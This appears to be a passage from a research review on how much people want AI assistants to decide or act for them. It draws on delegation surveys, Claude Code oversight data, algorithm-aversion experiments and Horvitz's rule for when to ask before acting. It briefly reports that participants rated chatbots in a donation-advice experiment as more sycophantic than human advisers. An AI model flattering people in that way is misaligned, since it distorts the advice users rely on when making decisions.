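Lubars and Tan's respondents had to imagine nearly all of this, because ChatGPT came out three years later. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question of 289 US adults who had all used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one from each area, which gave 2,601 answers. For each scenario, they asked how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

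| Area | Average answer (0–4) | Two of the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Translating; scheduling appointments |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 | Practising a language; making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes; adjusting heating and lighting |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions; budgeting |
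| Work | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims; sorting job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Interpreting symptoms; planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles; editing video |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress |

Mental health scored clearly differently from the other eight areas, but those eight lie within half a point of each other, so their exact order deserves little weight. Each area also includes different kinds of tasks. Travel, for example, includes following up on a lost suitcase, which few people would miss doing. Each scenario received fewer than 60 answers on average, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare scenarios. Most of the 45 scenarios are chores, and none resembles deciding whether to go to a friend's wedding.

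In 15.0% of all answers, people handed over the entire task, and in 16.0% they handed over none of it. The average for personal finance is in the middle of the table, but it had the third-highest share of people who wanted the AI to do everything (17.0%) and the second-highest share who wanted it to do nothing (18.7%). An assistant that gave everyone a medium amount of help with money would disappoint over a third of them.

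Wheeler and colleagues also looked at which other answers were associated with wanting more automation, holding the area, the scenario and people's backgrounds constant. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest association, with each extra point on a five-point scale corresponding to 0.47 more points of desired automation. On that estimate, someone who trusts the AI completely would want about 1.9 points more than someone who doesn't trust it at all, which is twice the gap between travel and mental health. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the same task (0.16 points) or expected to save money (0.07 for each point of expected savings). They wanted slightly less if they worried that their life would become less exciting or fulfilling (0.08 less for each point of worry), which is consistent with the bedtime story.

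Once the analysis included all of these, several other factors made no difference: concern about privacy, how much the task affected people's long-term well-being or identity, how much it affected others they cared about, and their general attitude to AI.

People were quite concerned about privacy, most of all in mental health and personal finance. Someone who fears that an assistant will leak their bank details may trust it less as a result, and the analysis would then count the whole effect as an effect of trust. The survey also can't show that trust comes before willingness to delegate. Some people may say they trust the AI because they have already decided they would hand over the task.

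People's willingness to delegate a task poorly predicted how much they would pay to automate it. Travel ranked first in the table, but the median person would pay only $3 a month to automate a travel task, compared with $8.99 for a work task. The respondents were more positive about AI than most Americans are. About 62% had a positive or very positive attitude to it, and 54% used chatbots or similar tools at least daily. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say in how it is used in their own lives.

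### Work

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of workers so far. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations answered questions about 844 tasks from their own jobs. After considering how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, they rated how much they wanted an AI to do the task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

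For 46.1% of the tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint. Only 7.1% averaged 4 or more, and most were near the middle, so the 46.1% figure doesn't mean that workers wanted to hand over almost half of their work. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of the favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average above the midpoint. One worker there wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of the workflow but ruled out using it for "content creation."

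Workers wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks where they feared losing their job (−0.22). Their desire for automation was only weakly correlated with whether AI experts thought AI could do the task (0.17).

Shao and colleagues also introduced the *Human Agency Scale*, which rates how much human involvement a task needs. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, at H3 the human and the AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often. Editing was the only occupation in which they mostly chose H5.

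Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and for the remaining quarter or so, workers wanted less than the experts thought necessary. So workers lean towards keeping a part in their work, though not on every task. The experts were judging the agents of early 2025, and would probably see less need for human involvement today.

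Part of the gap may have nothing to do with control. Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively. A worker who answered "considerable" may have wanted a say, or may just have known about difficulties that an AI researcher had never met. Workers can also lose their jobs by delegating them, a risk that people don't face in private life when they let an assistant book a holiday.

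### "How much?" and "who decides?"

Both surveys mainly measured how much of a task people want AI to do, rather than who they want to have the final say. One traveller might want an assistant to do everything involved in booking a hotel, including the payment, as long as they approve the hotel before it pays. They would answer "the entire amount", even though they keep the decision. Another might enjoy searching and booking, and want the assistant only to choose between two finalists. That traveller would answer "a little", despite handing over the decision.

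In Wheeler and colleagues' own results, people who thought a task needed more collaboration didn't want the AI to do any less of it, which suggests that the two are separate. The researchers also asked everyone who wanted at least some help to describe how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 answers they could classify, 66.2% described the AI helping or advising, 48.0% described it doing the task or producing the result, and 25.6% described both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

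Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while the person keeps authority over the important points. The direct support for this is thin, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or overrule. But people don't always mention what they take for granted. Someone who asks a friend to look for flights rarely adds that the friend shouldn't buy one. The share of people who want to keep such a right could therefore be far above 8.8%, though this question doesn't measure how far.

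Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, used a scale that comes closer to measuring the final say. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and two universities, asked 126 drivers, most of them in Germany, about 14 things a car might do. For each, drivers picked one or more of five levels:

- The driver does it without help (chosen 575 times).
- The driver does it, and the car makes suggestions (465).
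- The car does it if the driver approves (534).
- The car does it unless the driver vetoes it (258).
- The car does it (245).

The car does the same work whether the driver must approve an action or can veto it. The only difference is that if the driver says nothing, the car goes ahead under a veto but not under approval. Drivers chose approval about twice as often as veto. Asking them how much the car should do would not have revealed this preference.

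The stakes didn't explain the drivers' answers very well either. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 4 (the car just does it), weather updates averaged 2.77 and sending a text message 1.15. Overtaking another vehicle averaged 1.48, higher than changing the song at 1.11, even though a mistake in overtaking can kill someone. Drivers may have wanted less help with the song because people have their own taste in music. However, they had no details about the situation, and some may have been thinking of a self-driving car.

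Zepf and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation came from the function and how much from the driver. If $y_{if}$ is the level that driver $i$ prefers for function $f$, their result amounts to

$$y_{if} = \mu + \underbrace{a_i}_{20\%} + \underbrace{b_f}_{20\%} + \underbrace{e_{if}}_{60\%}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much more autonomy this driver likes than other drivers do, and $b_f$ is how much more autonomy drivers in general like for this function than for others. The percentages are shares of the variance. The remainder, $e_{if}$, combines this driver's preferences about this function in particular with noise. Each driver answered only once, so there is no way to tell how much of it is noise. An assistant that knew both what drivers usually want for music and what this driver usually wants could still miss this driver's particular preferences about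 music, and such preferences may account for up to 60% of the variance.

### What people do in conversations

Much of the evidence on what people actually do comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In spring 2026 it let three outside research groups study its usage data. Claude read each conversation and answered the researchers' questions about it, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of conversations. Anthropic could check their work for accuracy and for breaches of privacy, security or confidentiality, but otherwise had no say in what they published.

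*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them. The AI worked alone or nearly alone in 18.2%, a share that rose to 58.7% for making slides and 53.3% for converting documents but fell to 4.9% for personal medical guidance. Even so, nearly every kind of task had conversations across the whole scale.

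These figures partly reflect what chatbots can't do. Someone who asks about a rash still has to decide whether to see a doctor, because the chatbot can't go for them. The 72% also isn't directly comparable with the equal partnership that many workers preferred in 2025, because the two studies defined the fourth level of the scale differently. In the survey, it meant that the AI needed human input to complete the task, while in the chat study it meant that the human led. People may therefore be at a higher level in chats than workers said they wanted, but have no more control than they would like.

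The researchers also rated each task by how hard it would be to undo, who would see the result and how much harm a mistake could do. They rated 56% of tasks as consequential or high-stakes, which challenges the idea that people keep important matters to themselves. Legal and financial questions ranked highest. Anthropic says that over half of conversations involved people "delegating consequential tasks to AI", which overstates the result in two ways. About a third of the conversations contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is nearer 37%. People can also bring a task to an AI without letting it decide. A tenant who asks Claude to explain a clause in a lease has handed over some of the analysis, but still decides whether to sign.

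How people used Claude's answers suggests that they kept more control when the stakes were higher. Between the most trivial tasks and the most serious ones, the share of conversations in which people mainly used Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. But for the most serious tasks, people reworked the output less than they did for merely consequential ones (52% against 60%) and more often asked Claude to explain it (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues worry that oversight weakens where it is most needed. Another possible explanation is that people want to understand something before they sign it.

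After a misunderstanding, a few people handed the decision back to Claude by picking "no preference" when it offered them options or by telling it to sort the problem out.

All of these results depend on Claude's reading of the conversations. The researchers tested each measure on ten public conversations. Claude at first agreed with human labels 56% of the time, and the researchers reworded its instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because the test was small and they had tuned the instructions to pass it, the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

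### What people do with a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can change files and run commands on the user's computer, so it can act on its decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

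On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, if the owner of a small hotel wants a booking page, she might decide that guests can cancel up to a day before they arrive, and Claude might decide where in the code to track cancellations.

This is the best measurement so far of who decides what, but it doesn't measure who people want to decide. It counts every decision equally, regardless of how much the user cares about it. It also attributes to Claude any decision that the user never noticed. If Claude assumes that the hotel's guests must pay in advance, and the owner would have objected had she known, this counts as Claude's decision, just like one she was glad to hand over.

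People who knew more about their task got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert led to about 12. The number of actions measures how much work people hand over, and an expert can hand over a lot of work because they have already made the decisions. For example, an accountant who specifies every rule that a program must follow leaves Claude little to decide, even if the program takes a lot of work to write. The result therefore need not conflict with Steffel and Williams' experiments, in which people delegated more when a choice was harder for them.

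Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but only 3% of the approval prompts for individual actions. This fits the division between planning and execution, since people push back much more when the aim or the approach is at stake.

But the difference in rejection rates probably exaggerates the difference in how much people care. Most approval prompts are for routine commands that nobody would object to, while a plan gives the user many things to disagree with. People may also reject a plan just to get a better one. And a 97% approval rate could come from people who read each prompt and agree or from people who click without reading. It would take an experiment to find out whether they would notice a dangerous command.

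Many users have set Claude Code to skip some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic safety check, so it had a reason to present the prompts as a nuisance. But users had to change these settings deliberately, which would be hard to explain if they didn't find the prompts a nuisance.

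They kept supervising, though. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic analysis, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action beforehand.

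That seems plausible, but other factors could explain some of the change. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer object by rejecting one, so they have to interrupt instead. And people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving those who never minded. The reasons for interrupting also suggest that most users weren't trying to take a decision back. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected something, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 7% came because the user wanted to take the next step personally.

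### Comparing what people say with what they do

In the car study, drivers who imagined an autonomous assistant preferred approval to a veto by about two to one. Experienced users of Claude Code, by contrast, let the agent proceed and stop it if they don't like what they see, which is close to a veto.

Perhaps people change their minds with experience, or fail to foresee in a survey how tedious it is to approve everything. Wheeler and colleagues' finding that earlier use goes with a wish for more automation fits this explanation, but people who like delegating would also be the first to try it. The difference may instead come from the tasks, since a programmer can usually review an agent's work before anyone relies on it, while a driver can't do the same with an overtaking manoeuvre. To find out, researchers would need to ask people what they want, give them an agent and then watch the same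 people use it. Anthropic (2026) took a step in this direction by linking survey answers to people's use of Claude. Those who used it in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year, and were the most optimistic about the effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning. These answers are evidence of what people expect to happen, but provide little evidence of which decisions they would rather keep.

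Usage can also understate how much people want AI to do. In the 2025 survey of workers, Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use on Claude.ai. Some of those occupations may be small, and in others employers may not allow AI or the tools may not suit the work.

Defaults make usage data even harder to interpret. The February figures come from a time when Claude Code asked for permission unless the user changed the settings, so turning the prompts off took some effort and was evidence about the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. Many people will now run agents without approving each action simply because they never opened the settings, so measured delegation will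 rise even if nobody's wishes have changed.

A person who approves 97 prompts in 100 may still want the right to refuse. Participants in the experiments on control gave up money for rights that brought them little, and people may value the right to refuse an AI's actions in the same way. Users who switch the prompts off but stay ready to stop the AI seem to want that right without having to approve each action.

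### From code to private life

A programmer can test whether the agent's code works and, with the usual tools, restore yesterday's version if it doesn't. Most users don't mind which file holds the code that sends the confirmation email. These conditions are ideal for delegating execution, but they are much less common in private life, where, for example, a message can't be taken back once a friend has read it.

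Anthropic warns that its findings about Claude Code may not generalise to other products or kinds of work, and there isn't much other data to check them against. In its February study, Anthropic also looked at about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample included agents that made restaurant reservations, but they scored only 3 to 4 out of 10 for autonomy, meaning they mostly followed explicit instructions. These scores may reflect what diners want or how the developer designed the agent.

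Whether planning or execution matters more to people also depends on the task. In programming, people usually care about what to build and are happy to let Claude decide how to write it. For a condolence letter, deciding to send one is planning and choosing the words is execution. Almost everyone would agree that the widow should get a letter, but the wording makes it personal to the sender. Someone who kept 70% of the planning and left 80% of the execution to an assistant would be handing over most of what makes the letter theirs.

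The pattern from coding is a better guide to errands with a clear goal and a result that is easy to check. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 76.8% of the people who described how they wanted help with scheduling appointments asked the AI to do it for them. They presumably still want to choose which dentist to see, for example, but probably don't mind if the AI finds a free time. For support in emotional distress, 91.9% described collaborative help, and one person wanted the AI to act as "a sounding board".

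## What makes people accept or resist a machine's judgement?

People may be more or less willing to accept the same hotel recommendation depending on whether it comes from a friend or from software. Some people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even where the algorithm does better, a tendency researchers call *algorithm aversion*. (In this research, an "algorithm" can be anything from a statistical formula to a chatbot.) Other experiments have found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. Much of the apparent conflict between the best-known papers on each side comes from differences in what participants had seen before they chose.

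### Before and after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as business school admissions officers and predict, from real applications, how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In one study, the 361 participants were first split into four roughly equal groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the right answers, one saw the model's predictions and the right answers, one did both, and one skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

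In the studies that used this task, people's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's, yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. The same happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In three of the four studies that compared these groups, the effect was significant even among people who had just seen the model beat the human.

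People also judged the model's mistakes differently from their own. On a five-point scale, those who had skipped the first stage rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own results did not significantly change people's confidence in themselves, even though those results were worse than the model's.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was only a pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses.) Then they guessed again, and the researchers calculated

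$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{second guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. People also gave the algorithm's advice more weight when they predicted the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether a stranger would find someone attractive, funny and good company (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the result of the study about strangers, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

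The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it or were about evenly split. To check, Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people chose the algorithm, and when it was their own estimate, 66% did. So people often start out trusting an algorithm and quickly lose faith when they see it make a mistake. The gap between 88% and 66% has more to do with people wanting to rely on themselves, as in Owens and colleagues' quiz, than with disliking machines.

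The word "appreciation" overstates what Logg and colleagues found, though. In a further experiment, participants gave a weight of only 0.34 to an algorithm that combined 314 people's guesses, when they would have done best to adopt its answer outright. Seventy national security professionals largely ignored advice from people and algorithms alike, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

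People who use an assistant every day will see it make mistakes, but they will rarely see what would have happened without it. If an assistant books a flight that leaves four hours late, the traveller knows about the delay but probably never checks whether the flight they would have picked was late too. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could compare the model's errors with their own, so people could be even harsher on an assistant than those participants were on the model. But people don't always turn against a machine that makes mistakes. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to agree more with arguments from an "expert system" than from a human after seeing the system get things wrong.

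### Taste, special cases and moral choices

Attitudes also depend on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, ran advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithm version, a negligible difference. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. They explain the gap by arguing that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which seem to call for opinion or intuition.

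How objective a task seems depends partly on how someone describes it. In another experiment, people could use an algorithm to predict a stock index. Their reliance on it scored 0.41 when they read that prices follow numerical indicators and 0.22 when they read that prices follow feelings and intuition. The difference disappeared among people who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports that an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice likewise drew more clicks when it praised "objective, quantifiable data".

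Logg and colleagues' participants preferred an algorithm even for predicting romantic attraction, but they were predicting the feelings of a stranger called Julia or Mike, so their own love lives weren't at stake. The human advice also came from members of the public, who had no special knowledge of what Julia or Mike liked.

Medical research supports the idea that people's willingness to accept a machine's judgement depends on whose life the decision affects. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a comparable human. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about their case. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when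 the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

The resistance was also weaker than it first appeared. Three of these experiments varied how accurate the AI was in screening for skin cancer, assessing an emergency or implanting a pacemaker. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, point out that people preferred the AI when it was more accurate than the human. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI, the averages in these conditions ranged from 4.64 to 5.97. When the human was more accurate, people preferred the human by a wider margin.

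Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge agree in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), that people don't always reject medical AI. Being a machine counts against it, but better accuracy or a lower price can make up for that. In one experiment where people weighed all three factors, whether the provider was a human or a machine mattered slightly more than accuracy, and price mattered much less. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and it would probably have mattered more if the range had been wider.

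Moral content seems to be a further obstacle. Bigman and Gray (2018) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Young and Monroe (2019) connected people's acceptance of an AI's choices in sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving some people means harming others, with how much of a mind they thought the AI had. This resembles the stock experiment, where learning that algorithms could understand emotions made people more willing to use one for a task that seemed to need intuition. Smaller decisions have a moral side too. A guest who must choose between a friend's wedding and a sister's graduation may think that software is unfit to say which of them to let down, however well it knows the calendar. (Wanting to escape the blame could pull the guest the other way.)

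### Capability and the need for personal treatment

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain all these results. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task calls for treating someone as an individual. To test this, they combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

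They measured preference with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average responses to the AI and the human, divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means that people preferred the AI. Where both conditions held, $d$ was 0.27, a small preference for AI. Everywhere else it was −0.50, a medium-sized preference for humans. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further, here after the removal of eight outliers:

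| | Little need for personal treatment | Need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the studies covered 93 kinds of decision. People tended to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and humans for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so the ratings may not match how participants in the original studies saw the tasks. Results also varied widely within each group of decisions. In the only group where people preferred AI on average, the researchers' prediction interval for further results ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new experiment of that kind could still find mild aversion to AI.

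The account explains Dietvorst and colleagues' results fairly well. Before people saw the model's mistakes, they were more confident in it than in the human, and afterwards they were about equally confident in both. The account predicts that people would choose the human once the model no longer seemed more capable, and most did. But it doesn't fully explain why mistakes matter so much. Among people who had more confidence in the human, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't.

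It is also compatible with Castelo and colleagues' distinction between objective and subjective tasks, since they think people avoid algorithms for subjective tasks because people expect algorithms to do them badly. The supplement offers some support for this. Coders rated how emotional each task was, and emotional content made no significant difference among tasks where AI seemed more capable. So an emotional task may put people off mainly because they doubt a machine can do it.

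The medical experiments are a harder test. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives skin cancer as an example of the need for personal treatment, and reports that patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI is more accurate. Yet Pezzo and Beckstead found the reverse in some cases, including skin cancer screening. A trade-off fits their evidence better than a rule with two conditions: when people want individual attention, an AI has to be better by a larger margin for them to choose it. Moral decisions don't clearly fit either question, unless people think machines lack the ability to make moral judgements.

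In the rough formula for when people keep a decision, most of these findings concern $g$, how much better they expect the other party to choose. An assistant could raise $g$ by being more accurate, but also by showing that it understands the person's circumstances. For example, a traveller with a bad knee might trust its choice of hotel more if it mentioned that the room was on the ground floor.

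### Being able to change the answer

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) looked for ways to make people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. Participants had to predict students' scores on a maths test. After learning that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, they chose between using the model and relying entirely on themselves.

When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% did. Another group could overrule the model completely on ten of the 20 students, and 73% of them chose it. In a second experiment with the same task, Dietvorst and colleagues made the permitted adjustment smaller and smaller:

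| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, even though two percentiles can do very little about an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but don't particularly want more. People who could adjust the predictions also made smaller errors than those who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model. In a later experiment, people who had been free to adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied and more willing to use an algorithm again.

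People want to adjust forecasts from other people as well as from machines. When participants chose between their own forecasts and a previous participant's, they liked the other person's forecasts better if they could modify them. This fits the evidence that people who pay for control mostly want the outcome to be partly their own doing.

People accepted the model even when they could move its predictions by only two percentiles. They didn't have the final say, because they couldn't reject a prediction they thought was badly wrong. This suggests an assistant that lets people change or cancel its choice should be at least as acceptable. But their changes can make the result worse. In the airline task, people who could overrule ten forecasts made large changes and did no better than people who couldn't change anything, even though many more of them had chosen the model.

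A designer could use the same findings to win people over without giving them any real influence. A guest who picks the wrapping paper might be happier to let an assistant choose the gift, but would have no say in the gift. When a prediction has a right answer, a nearly meaningless adjustment may do no harm if it leads people to use a better method. But a gift has no right answer, so the guest's influence over it has value in itself.

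### Current assistants

The studies Qin and colleagues combined all date from 2022 or earlier, and most of the algorithms in them were simple models or imaginary systems. Aversion seems to have weakened since. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research, covering 76,142 people, and found mild aversion on average ($d$ = −0.21). Aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic experiments. The trend could reflect better systems, more familiarity with them, or changes in what researchers chose to study. Individual results ranged from −2.43 to 1.66, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular task.

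Recent experiments also cast doubt on the idea that people generally dislike machines. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. She found no evidence of aversion to algorithms.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants make a real decision about a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and more often gave reasons for their recommendations. Yet donations didn't differ between the groups. Human advice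 had no effect either, so this isn't evidence that people resist AI in particular. But it suggests that an assistant's good ratings are weak evidence that people want it to decide for them.

The preference that Logg and colleagues found therefore seems to extend to chatbots, at least in how people rate the advice. The need for personal treatment may still matter, since Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted the least automation in mental health. But assistants can now remember a person's history and ask about their circumstances, which may weaken the belief that a machine treats everyone alike. Longoni and colleagues found that resistance disappeared when people merely read that the care was personalised.

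Neither Antoniou's evaluations nor the donation experiment shows how people react after a current assistant makes a mistake. The closest evidence is that experienced Claude Code users give it more freedom than new users do, even though they must have seen far more of its errors. However, this group excludes people who gave up on it. Users can also step in and correct its work, which Dietvorst and colleagues' later experiments suggest would make its mistakes easier to tolerate.

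Most of this research is about advice, and people may accept advice from a system that they wouldn't allow to act. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results from more than 119,000 people, distinguishes between accepting AI as a tool and accepting it as an agent that can make decisions with some autonomy. This distinction affects how far the older findings apply, because people can partly follow advice about a number, for example by giving it a weight of 0.45, but they can't partly accept a purchase such as a plane ticket. When an assistant acts without asking, the person gets its choice in full. This is similar to the position of participants who could use the model's predictions only if they left them unchanged, and fewer than half of those participants chose the model.

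## When is it worth asking before acting?

Asking a question takes up a person's attention, but an assistant that acts without asking may book the wrong flight. It can weigh these two risks if it can estimate how likely each outcome is and how much the person would mind it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses such estimates in a rule for when to ask, and researchers still build on that rule.

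### A threshold for acting

Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that worked alongside the email software Outlook. LookOut had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, to estimate the probability that a user wanted to schedule something. It made this estimate whenever the user opened a message, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or do nothing.

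Call this probability $p$. The program may act or not, and the user may want the action or not, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. With $A$ for acting and $G$ for the user having the goal, the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{do nothing}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

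Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which acting is better:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{\big[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)\big] + \big[u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)\big]}$$

The numerator is the harm of an unwanted action, and the second bracket in the denominator is the benefit of a wanted one. Suppose the utilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

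| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An unwanted appointment does harm of 1 and a wanted one brings a benefit of 0.5, so the threshold $p^*$ is 1/1.5, or two thirds. The threshold rises if the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window is more annoying then. It falls if the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse.

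Horvitz then adds asking as a third option. Asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the action, and worse when they do. In the table, asking is worth 0.9 either way. Doing nothing is worth $1 - 0.5p$, which is more than asking only when $p$ is below 0.2. Acting is worth $p$, which is more than asking only when $p$ is above 0.9. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and act above 90%. The gain from asking is largest when $p$ is two thirds, where the other two options are each worth 0.67. If asking lowered the value by more than a third of a point instead of a tenth, it would never be the best option.

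*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any number of options. Each option's expected utility plotted against $p$ is a straight line, so the best choice can change only where two lines cross. Some options may not be best for any value of $p$.

### Which option, and whose choice?

LookOut had to infer whether the user wanted anything done. An agent told to book a flight has a clear task but may not have enough information to choose the flight. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to this situation. Its agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it estimates how good its best choice would be after each possible answer and averages the results. The question's value is that average minus the value of choosing now, and the agent asks only if the question's value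 exceeds $c$, the penalty for asking.

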